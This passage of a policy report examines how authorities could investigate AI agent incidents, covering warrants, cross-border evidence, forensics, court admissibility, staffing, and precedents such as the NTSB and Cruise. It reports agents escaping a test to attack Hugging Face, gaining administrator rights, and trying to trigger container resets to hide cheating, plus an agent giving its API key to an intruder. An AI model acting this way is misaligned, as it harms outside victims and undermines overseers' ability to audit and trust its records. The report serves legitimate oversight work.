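Pfefferkorn considers that warrant properly narrow, but worries about "reverse prompt warrants" that collect data on everyone who typed a common phrase. For an agent, searching for a command that contains a random 20-character file name should identify very few accounts, but searching for "Scan this network for weaknesses" could identify thousands of people who do this work professionally.

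Companies can also make such searches impossible. Warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually changed how it stored that data so that it could not comply. If AI companies did the same with prompts, police would lose one of the few ways to trace an attack to an account.

### Requests across borders

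Agents, victims, users and AI companies are often in different countries. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American warrant covers data that a US provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act also lets foreign police send orders directly to American companies if their country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. But British police cannot use their agreement to target American citizens or anyone in the United States, which is a problem when they do not yet know who was directing the agent.

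Other countries generally have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under the second government's law. This often takes months, and a preservation request renewed once preserves the evidence for only 180 days.

The European Union has a faster route. Its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, has applied since August 18, 2026. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another, and the provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order lasts 60 days, and the authority can extend it by 30. Orders for content need a judge's approval and are available only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years and for certain listed offences, including attacks on computer systems.

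This should matter a great deal to OpenAI, which serves its European users through an Irish company. Its policy, written before the regulation applied, in most cases requires police from outside Ireland to go through diplomatic or government channels. With the new orders, French police could get a transcript before a 30-day deletion period ends.

It is less clear which AI services the regulation covers. It applies to communication services, and to other services if storing data is a defining part of what they do for users. A chatbot that keeps a searchable history of conversations arguably meets that test. An API that deletes each request after answering it seems much less likely to meet it, but a hacker's agent may use such an API.

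### When the model runs on the suspect's machine

A suspect can avoid AI companies altogether by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. No provider then has logs, but police who seize the computer may get the model itself, which the outside researchers at OpenAI never had.

Investigators can hash the file of model weights and compare the result with the hashes of published versions. If one matches, they know exactly which model the suspect used and can run replays without asking a company. A different hash might mean that the suspect retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, or only that someone compressed it to fit on a smaller machine. The largest open-weight models need more memory than a home computer has, so some suspects will rent servers. The rental company will at least have payment records.

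The transcript is less certain to survive, because software ranges from saving every session to saving nothing. Prompts held only in the computer's memory disappear when the computer is switched off, so police have to decide whether to copy the memory before they unplug anything.

The study of OpenClaw by Gruber and Hilgert gives examiners a place to start on the disk. By Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account, it sorts the traces of an agent into five groups. Each could help in a criminal case:

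| Group | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Context | What the agent had been told, and what it remembered |
| Configuration | Which model, accounts and tools the owner had given it |
| Execution | Which commands it ran |
| Model interaction | What the scaffold sent to the model and what came back |
| Scheduling | What the agent was due to do later |

These traces can be valuable even when the model runs elsewhere and the provider has deleted its records. But because OpenClaw's behaviour varies, a scheduled task on the disk proves only that the agent created it. Investigators need the owner's message to establish that the owner asked for one. Gruber and Hilgert also controlled their own setup, whereas a suspect may have deleted files or edited the agent's notes.

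An agent might also keep working after police seize the computer it runs on. If they leave a laptop connected to the internet, OpenClaw could go on sending emails or overwriting its own notes in the evidence room. Examiners should cut off the laptop's network access and work on a copy of the disk. If they start the agent to see what it does, they will change the evidence.

### Getting the evidence into court

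An American court will admit a transcript only if there is enough evidence that it is what the prosecutor claims. This requirement, called authentication, is usually not hard to meet. A qualified person can certify how a company's system produces its records, or that a copy has the same hash as the original. The chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it, helps rebut a claim that somebody altered it.

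Authenticating a record does not show that its contents are true. A transcript from the July attack could be a genuine OpenAI record and still contain a result that an agent had falsified. Evidence that keeps changing, such as a document store, is harder to authenticate. If police copy it a week after the incident, they need other records to show what changed in between.

An agent's chain of thought may be easy to admit as evidence in American courts, but it proves little about a human defendant. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements that people make outside court, and American courts have generally held that output a machine generates by itself is not such a statement. An agent's remark that Hugging Face was off limits would help to show what OpenAI knew only if an employee had read it, or an alert about it, in time to act.

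An expert witness will need to present findings from replays or training data. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Repeated replays with a stated error rate have a reasonable chance of meeting this test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect findings from black-box access to be the hardest to get admitted.

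A proposed Rule 707 would require courts to apply the reliability tests of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the output would count as expert opinion had a person given it. A committee of the federal courts published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule still needs the Supreme Court's approval and a period for Congress to object, so on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

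The rule would probably apply if a prosecutor offered an AI system's classification of 1,300 transcripts by motive, but probably not if the evidence were a plain list of the commands an agent ran, because the list expresses no opinion. Even without the rule, defendants in the United States have a constitutional right to question the witnesses against them. They cannot cross-examine a language model, so prosecutors would be wise to have a person check the analysis and testify about it.

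### When witnesses stop talking

An inquiry that begins with a report of a crime may end by finding a safety failure. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's inquiry began with such a report. Once OpenAI identified itself, the people who could best explain the attack were engineers who had been running a test.

On June 27, an employee advised that the test need not stop. A safety investigator would want to ask that person what they had seen and how they had understood it, and a prosecutor pursuing wilful blindness would ask the same questions. Any competent lawyer would tell the employee to say nothing to either. In the United States, individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but a company cannot use that right to withhold its records. A criminal inquiry may therefore obtain every transcript and still not learn why people made the decisions they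 did.

The threat of prosecution can lead companies to keep better records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision about safeguards before making it, because a recorded risk assessment may defeat a claim of recklessness. These records would also help later investigators, unless the company routes them through its lawyers and then claims privilege over them.

American authorities can run civil and criminal inquiries into the same events at the same time, but they may not use the civil inquiry as a cover for collecting criminal evidence. A judge can pause a civil lawsuit until the criminal case is over. Secrecy rules stop prosecutors from passing on most of what a grand jury hears, but a regulator can often give its files to prosecutors, so a witness has to assume that it will.

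A British court found a better way to divide evidence between police and safety investigators after a plane crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people. Police asked for material held by the air accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court gave the police film from the cockpit but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, partly because releasing it might make future witnesses less willing to talk.

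The same division would suit agent incidents. Police and safety investigators could receive identical, hashed copies of the transcripts, logs and model. The safety investigators would keep their interviews confidential. Prosecutors would lose some admissions, but they could still interview people themselves and build a case from the records.

Police should lead in an espionage case, since the operators are unlikely to speak candidly to a safety investigator. When a developer's own test has gone wrong, candid interviews are more useful, and the safety inquiry should go first unless there is evidence that someone intended the harm. Investigators often cannot tell for days or weeks which kind of case they have, so the law would need to protect safety interviews from the start. Protection offered later will not reassure an engineer who has already talked to a lawyer.

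## What skills, staff and computing do investigators need?

An authority that obtains an AI agent's transcripts needs both forensic examiners and engineers who work with agents, as well as several other kinds of staff. Most of the 1,300 transcripts from the July attack have small gaps. Greenblatt and his colleagues attribute these partly to container resets, which return an agent's workspace to an earlier state and erase the record of its latest actions. But some agents also tried to trigger resets to hide evidence of cheating, apparently without success. A forensic examiner who had never seen a reset might mistake every gap for tampering, while an engineer who sees resets every day might not suspect any of them.

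### The team for one serious incident

A case as serious as July's needs seven kinds of expertise. In a smaller case, one person could cover two or three of them.

| Member | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Cut off the agent's access without wiping its machines | Trace every system and account it reached | Check that the repairs hold |
| Digital forensics examiner | Copy and hash the shortest-lived records | Match the developer's logs against the victim's | Complete the chain of custody |
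| Machine learning engineer | Identify the exact model and get the company to preserve it with its scaffold | Make the transcripts searchable and set up replays | Run replays in large numbers and search the training data |
| Specialist in model behaviour | Read a few transcripts for signs that the agent knew it was overstepping | Design the searches and check what the AI analysts report | Test competing explanations |
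| Lawyer | Send preservation demands | Demand specific records and negotiate access | Contest redactions and settle what the team can publish |
| Interviewer | Find out who was on duty | Question the staff who saw the alerts | Return to witnesses whose accounts conflict with the records |
| Expert in the affected sector | Judge what harm could still spread | Explain what normal operation looks like | Advise on what similar organisations should change |

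The responder and the examiner can conflict on the first day, because the responder wants to turn the machine off and the examiner wants to copy its memory first. They should agree in advance which takes priority.

If evidence is copied late, investigators may be unable to tell whether it was altered. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. By July 19, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the server, so the outside researchers could not rule out tampering, though they thought it unlikely.

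The sector expert will differ by case. The financial assistant case would need someone who knows how a firm normally approves a transaction. The Hugging Face case would need someone who has run a large software repository and can tell a routine change from a malicious one.

### What public bodies have and what they lack

Public bodies already employ most of these people, but rarely in the same agency. Police forces have forensic examiners and trained interviewers. National cybersecurity agencies have incident responders, and financial and medical regulators know their own sectors. Public bodies mainly lack engineers who have trained or run large models and researchers who have studied why models behave as they do.

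The EU's AI Office has gone further than most in hiring technical staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission told the European Parliament that most people in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for specialists in model evaluation, interpretability, data poisoning and prompt injection, among many other subjects. It also covers lawyers with experience of audits or investigations, and operations staff to track what each company has sent and which deadlines have passed. The outside team needed similar tracking to know what was still missing, because OpenAI sent its transcripts in several overlapping batches.

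The call does not mention digital forensics, incident response or interviewing witnesses. The AI Office could therefore be able to test a model but need others to secure a server or question an engineer. Police forces tend to have those skills but need help testing models. A joint team would suit both, provided they agree to form it before an incident.

### Why investigators need AI and a computing budget

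A person reading one item a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks, to read the 70,000 messages and files from the July attack. A team of seven working on nothing else would need just over four weeks. Neither estimate includes time to read the transcripts.

One item a minute is also optimistic. About 6,000 of the items were files, and the agents had split each one into hundreds or thousands of fragments. Many messages were strings of capital letters and underscores, full of names the agents had invented. The outside researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

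Investigators have to use AI for this, even though AI analysts make errors, and the AI is expensive. The outside team's $400,000 in credits came to about $67,000 for each day on site. Ten inquiries of that size in a year would cost about $4 million. A regulator would have to pay for the credits, because it should not accept free ones from a company it is investigating.

Speed matters as well as cost. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, or 6.5 billion in total. One pass through them would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the processing limit OpenAI first gave the team, and 16 minutes at the final limit. An agency whose own machines could process a million tokens a minute would need four and a half days. That is tolerable for a single search, but investigators will usually have further questions after seeing the results.

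A commercial model may refuse to analyse the evidence, even if an agency can easily afford to use it. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol initially hindered the researchers, presumably because a transcript of a break-in looks much like a request for help with one. OpenAI then gave them access without those safeguards, and they called this access crucial. A public body should arrange such access with more than one supplier before it has a case, and keep a downloadable model on its own machines as a slower fallback.

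### How many people do this work?

Published counts of the AI Office's staff vary. An older European Commission page gives more than 125, the reply to Parliament gave more than 140, and Forkast put the total at roughly 165 in August 2026. Most of the staff do not work on enforcement, since the Office also promotes AI research and adoption.

Seventy-one people work in the two units responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and the other covers the risks of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates those models, slightly fewer than the "over 40" in the parliamentary reply. The unit's staff also have to develop tests and supervise companies that have had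 no incident. A team of seven drawn entirely from that unit would take up about a fifth of its staff.

The Commission expects about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027, but it may postpone or cancel them if the budget falls short. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

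National authorities matter just as much for agents that businesses build on someone else's model. Member states had to report these authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission by August 2, 2025, and must do so every two years, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The next reports are therefore due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules take effect, which leaves little time to hire if the reports reveal a shortage. The European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

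Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its technical staff alone outnumbered everyone now working in the AI Office's two enforcement units. However, the institute is mainly a research body and has no comparable enforcement powers.

In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Computing alone for the ten inquiries in the earlier example would cost 40 percent of that.

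State attorneys general have many lawyers who know consumer protection, but they usually hire technical experts case by case. Limited capacity is a particular problem for states because their budgets are smaller, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI could share one technical team. This would cost each office much less than building its own, and OpenAI wouldn't have to explain the same logs 15 times.

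### Pay and the shortage of people

| Employer | Pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, contract specialist at the lowest step | About €53,000 a year, plus 16% for eligible expatriates |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff in 2025 | Roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
| US federal government, ceiling on the ordinary scale | Just under $200,000 a year |
| METR, highest advertised salary | $503,000 a year |
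| Anthropic, average wage cost | More than $1.2 million a year |

The EU figure comes from the pay scale for contract agents, which starts at €4,449 a month for university-level posts (EU Jobs Aggregator, *Europol senior agent software developer*, 2026). Experienced recruits start higher. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives the company's average cost per person per month. That average may include shares and can hide large differences between jobs, so it does not show what a typical engineer takes home. Even so, the pay gap is far too wide for a public body to close.

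Money alone does not secure enough skilled staff, as METR's experience shows. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and paying all 35 of its staff the top advertised salary for a year would use a quarter of that. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talented people was holding it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger. METR researcher Neev Parikh would like ten times as many people in the field.

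METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks clear regulation might persuade more employees of AI companies to join METR. Its salaries are close to what those companies pay, but it cannot offer shares, which may matter a great deal to someone whose employer is growing quickly.

METR has struggled to find people who can do original research on the most capable models, but an incident team needs perhaps only two of them. The other five members can come from large existing professions, at salaries that governments already pay.

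Even so, governments make it harder to recruit and keep investigators. Transformer reports that the AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and that many European experts have moved to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Candidates must also pass a general EU selection test. *Make a difference* (2026), a European Commission job notice for a legal officer, offers a one-year first contract with a nine-month probation and sets a six-year limit in all. An investigator in such a post would have to leave when the limit is reached, with experience that few others have, and the most obvious next employers would be the companies they had been investigating.

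New audit laws may worsen the shortage. Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require outside bodies to check AI companies' compliance every year and evaluate catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Those bodies would recruit from the same small group. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one." Auditors who already know a company's systems could be very useful after an incident, but they should not lead the inquiry if they approved the safeguards that failed.

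### Training for police

Most police forces need examiners who can recognise an agent's traces on a laptop, know which records a company will soon delete, and have someone to call when they need other technical help. They don't need their own specialist in model behaviour.

Existing training networks could teach much of this. The US Secret Service has run a computer forensics institute in Alabama since 2008 for state and local police, prosecutors and judges. In a 2023 report on ChatGPT, Europol, the EU's police agency, urged forces to improve their understanding of language models. INTERPOL and a United Nations research institute have produced a toolkit on using AI responsibly in police work, but that is a different skill from investigating AI agents. An officer who uses AI well to search case files may still not know where an agent stores its memory.

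Police forces also have to fit agent cases into long queues for device examination. In 2022, inspectors found more than 25,000 devices waiting in England and Wales. A seized laptop can wait, but AI providers often delete their records within that time, so forces should first teach every officer to ask for a preservation request on the day they suspect an agent was involved.

A practical test would be a better measure of such training than attendance figures. Assessors could give trained and untrained examiners copies of the same disk, with OpenClaw installed and a known history of commands. They could then compare how many of the commands each examiner found, and how often each wrongly attributed an agent's action to its owner.

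### Borrowing and sharing experts

Special pay scales can help fill the few posts that are hardest to recruit for. The UK institute's advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus an allowance that made up about half the total. This raised pay for scarce skills without changing it for everyone else. In July, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). The British government could probably pay as much for someone to investigate AI accidents.

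Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, bring in current knowledge quickly. An engineer from an AI company would know how such companies store transcripts and where those records usually have gaps. The engineer should not work on a case about their own employer, and a case about a competitor is nearly as problematic because it would show them the competitor's methods. Company secondees could instead build tools or train staff. Universities and national cybersecurity agencies are safer sources of investigators.

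Shared laboratories spread the cost of equipment and of the scarcest specialists. The FBI's regional computer forensics laboratories already work this way, and local forces lend them officers who learn while working on cases. Several regulators and police forces could share a similar laboratory for AI agent incidents, with computing, an archive of older models and a team to run replays. They would have to agree on whose cases take priority, because a large incident would mean they all needed the laboratory at the same time.

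Retained experts cost little until an authority needs them, but authorities and companies may all need the same ones. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office, works with the UK institute and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought it in after incidents. If OpenAI's agents escaped again, American and European authorities might ask for help from the same 35 people at METR, some of whom could already be working for OpenAI's inquiry.

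METR discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, and a court might well accept it as an expert. But lawyers for the company or the victim would certainly ask about the free computing it accepts and its need for companies' cooperation. The AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which recently met for the first time. The panel can help interpret findings, though its members have other jobs and may not be free to spend a month reading logs.

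Exercises are the cheapest of these measures, and an authority could hold one within weeks. The organisers would write a fictional incident and play the part of the company. They might hand over only a third of the transcripts, claim that the set is complete and schedule the rest for deletion on day 30. They would see whether the investigators sent a preservation demand, noticed that transcripts were missing and got their computing approved in time. Anthropic's published transcript of the Mythos 5 incident would give participants real material to practise on.

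### Protecting the investigators' own systems

Two attacks on METR's systems in 2026 show how an investigator's own security can fail. METR's account of the attacks (2026) sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity. The highest level includes information about training processes and internal incidents, which are the main subjects of an inquiry into why an agent misbehaved.

The March incident began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive data and was running agents on a personal rented server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An intruder asked an agent for its key for accessing AI models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits, around 50% more than the outside team spent on the whole OpenAI inquiry.

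METR did not notice sooner because its normal work also uses enormous numbers of tokens. It received no bill because the credits were free, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. A public body with a large computing allowance could easily have the same problem.

In May, attackers used agents to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR had also exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive transcripts. METR took the faulty service offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found and reported the flaw, which METR believes the attackers never discovered.

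Strict rules for sensitive files would not have prevented this, because someone had put the files in the wrong place. METR now keeps its public services separate from its internal systems, has hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. It had already been commissioning outside advice and testing its security at least once a year, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

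A security breach is more serious for an authority that holds evidence for a trial, because a defendant could argue that the intruder had altered the transcripts. The authority would need hashed copies stored elsewhere to prove otherwise. It should keep the evidence on machines with no internet connection, cap spending on every API key, and hire its security staff before it accepts its first transcript.

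## What do existing accident investigation bodies show?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents with just over 400 staff. It can do this partly because it borrows experts from the companies involved, though it doesn't let them write the findings. Its record is probably the best argument for a similar body for AI agents. But investigations of cyberattacks, driverless cars and automated trading have gone less smoothly, and in some ways agents resemble those cases more than they resemble aircraft.

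### Independence and borrowed experts

Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it a separate agency in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the department's broad regulatory and operational role meant that an accident might expose failings in its own work. The NTSB cannot write safety rules or punish anyone for breaking them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board has limited independence from the White House. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. But in May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

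The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 416 staff in September 2025, down from 445 a year earlier. The agency's annual budget is $145 million, about three-quarters of which pays for staff. Only 49 posts are in research and engineering, the office that extracted data from 529 recorders and other devices in 2025. The agency issued 1,436 investigation reports that year, at an average cost of about $100,000. But board members voted on only 18 of them, and a major case costs far more than average.

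Companies and other organisations supply experts to NTSB investigations through the party system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, is automatically a party to aviation investigations. The NTSB chooses the other parties and admits only those with useful expertise, according to its *The Party System*. The parties' specialists report to the NTSB, help collect the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They can propose findings, which the NTSB publishes, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The NTSB excludes anyone in a legal job and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. A party that withholds information can lose its place, under a rule reproduced by FindLaw.

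The outside inquiry at OpenAI worked almost the other way round, with the researchers as guests of the company.

The party system has critics too. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, written by a lawyer for a pilots' association, objects that manufacturers take part in investigations while pilots and bereaved families rarely do. Manufacturers therefore see evidence long before the people who may sue them. If a body that investigates AI incidents copied the system, it should give a victim such as Hugging Face the same standing as the developer.

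### Powers, and protection from lawsuits

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and a federal court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under the Code, anyone who knowingly withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority can also be imprisoned for up to ten years. A similar offence for agent incidents could cover a company that hid or deleted the model involved.

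In return, the law limits how others can use the results. No part of an NTSB report is admissible in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court threw out a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. NTSB regulations do let litigants use investigators' factual reports, so victims can still obtain the underlying evidence.

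This rule makes it easier for a company to cooperate, but it would not remove an AI developer's legal worries, because it covers only lawsuits for damages. California is seeking civil penalties and changes in OpenAI's practices, and a rule with the same wording probably wouldn't stop the state from using an investigator's report to support those claims. It would not stop a prosecutor from using the report either.

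### A year on the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) and its annual report give the main steps of the investigation:

| Time after the collision | Step |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The NTSB learned of the accident |
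| Next day | A team began work at the scene |
| 37 days | The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from planes |
| Six months | It held a three-day public hearing |
| 363 days | The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations |

Thirteen organisations were parties to the investigation, including the Army, the airline, the helicopter's maker and the air traffic controllers' union. The public record runs to more than 19,000 pages. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy thanked 89 staff by name, more than a fifth of the agency, though many will have worked on other cases at the same time.

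Much of the NTSB's explanation of the DCA midair collision depended on comparing three recordings, one from each aircraft and one from the control tower. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes two messages that the helicopter crew did not fully receive. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told them about an airliner "circling" to another runway, but poor reception cut out that word. Less than 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

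Someone who heard only the tower's recording might have concluded that the crew ignored a clear instruction. Someone investigating an AI incident can make the same mistake by reading what a user or another program sent to an agent and assuming the scaffold passed all of it to the model.

The first 15 findings mostly rule out explanations, such as fatigue, mechanical failure and bad weather. One of them rules out understaffing, which many people would have found an obvious explanation. The tower had fewer controllers than its target, but enough were on duty that night for separate people to handle helicopters and planes. The supervisor had left the two jobs combined, which overloaded the controller. Reports on agent incidents should also list the causes that investigators have excluded and the evidence for excluding them. Otherwise a plausible early theory, like Anthropic's first diagnosis,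 can survive because nobody recorded whether it had been tested.

The investigators also looked well beyond the controller and the crew. They found that the FAA had designed a helicopter route that passed directly beneath planes coming in to land, and had failed to act on data showing repeated close encounters. The FAA received 33 of the 50 recommendations, and would have been investigating its own conduct if it had led the inquiry.

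### Recommendations without force

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, but recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 it has closed. They have still refused some important ones. Homendy wrote that the FAA took no action on 13 of the 40 recommendations the NTSB made after two earlier airline crashes.

One of the refusals relates directly to the Washington collision. For about two decades, the NTSB has recommended equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), this equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* (2026) reports that the FAA had still not required it when Homendy testified in February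 2026. Homendy said a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, while fitting the equipment to an airliner costs about $50,000.

Congress began to act only after 67 people died. In December 2025, the Senate passed a bill requiring the equipment. A separate House bill would require the government to act on the recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (March 2026).

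A body that investigates AI incidents would have even less influence without a regulator to back it. It should at least be able to require a public response to each recommendation within a fixed time, so that a company that rejects one has to explain why before the next incident.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Biden administration modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board loosely on the NTSB but gave it a much weaker legal basis. A 2021 executive order created the board, which began work in 2022. According to OODA Loop's *Cyber Safety Review Board Launched by DHS*, it was part of the Department of Homeland Security, had no subpoena power, and had 15 members who did not need Senate confirmation.

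The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not choose its own cases. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could assign one (CISA, 2024). The executive order that created the board required it to start with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that compromised several federal agencies. The board instead examined a flaw in widely used software, and never produced a review of SolarWinds.

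Many members of the Cyber Safety Review Board came from the industry it reviewed. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists a Google vice president as deputy chair, along with a co-founder of CrowdStrike. Private members had to disclose their finances and were supposed to act in a personal capacity. Appointing them brought in expertise that the government would have struggled to hire. But it complicated the Department of Homeland Security's request for subpoena power, because some members worked full-time in the private sector (The Washington Times, 2024) and few companies would want a competitor's executive to be able to demand their documents.

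Even so, the board carried out one very good investigation. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft digital key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board's report, published in April 2024, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Another member stood in for the Google executive as deputy chair during the review.

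Two of the board's findings are relevant to AI agents. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs, which many other customers did not have. Microsoft had also told the public that the key probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It later found no evidence that the file had contained the key, but corrected its account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board, an outside body, improved the public record even though it could not compel Microsoft to do anything.

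Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate, since the US government is a major customer and some of the victims were senior officials. A company with less to lose could have refused. The board also never learned how the hackers got the key.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was reportedly midway through a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies (Security Magazine, *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, 2025). Because Congress had never written the board into law, the administration could stop its work with a memo, whereas ending the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

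### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The first impact might have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the dragging was the car's mistake. Regulators most needed to know about the dragging, and Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, did not mention it.

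The day after the crash, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that meeting. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection had probably interfered with it, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

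| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
| Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred |

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company that had cost General Motors billions. The suspension came only three weeks after the crash and did much more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators do not have the same power over most AI developers, which need no permit to test an agent internally.

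The regulators could have avoided much of the trouble by demanding the complete video and the car's data at the start, and by comparing what each had received. An authority that accepts a company's summary of an agent's transcript is in the same position as the Department of Motor Vehicles was on October 3.

### The flash crash and its audit trail

Air accidents usually involve one or two aircraft. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents responding to each other, so a closer precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. More than half of that loss happened in about five minutes, and the index recovered most of the sudden fall within half an hour.

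The two federal market regulators published their joint explanation on September 30, 147 days later. They traced the crash to a spiral in futures contracts, which let investors bet on the future level of share prices:

1. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price.
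2. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts, then began selling them to each other.
3. This pushed up the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew as prices fell. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.
5. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

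This could happen without any of these programs malfunctioning. An investigator who read the log of only one program might have seen nothing wrong. Investigators could explain what happened only from records that showed how the programs affected each other.

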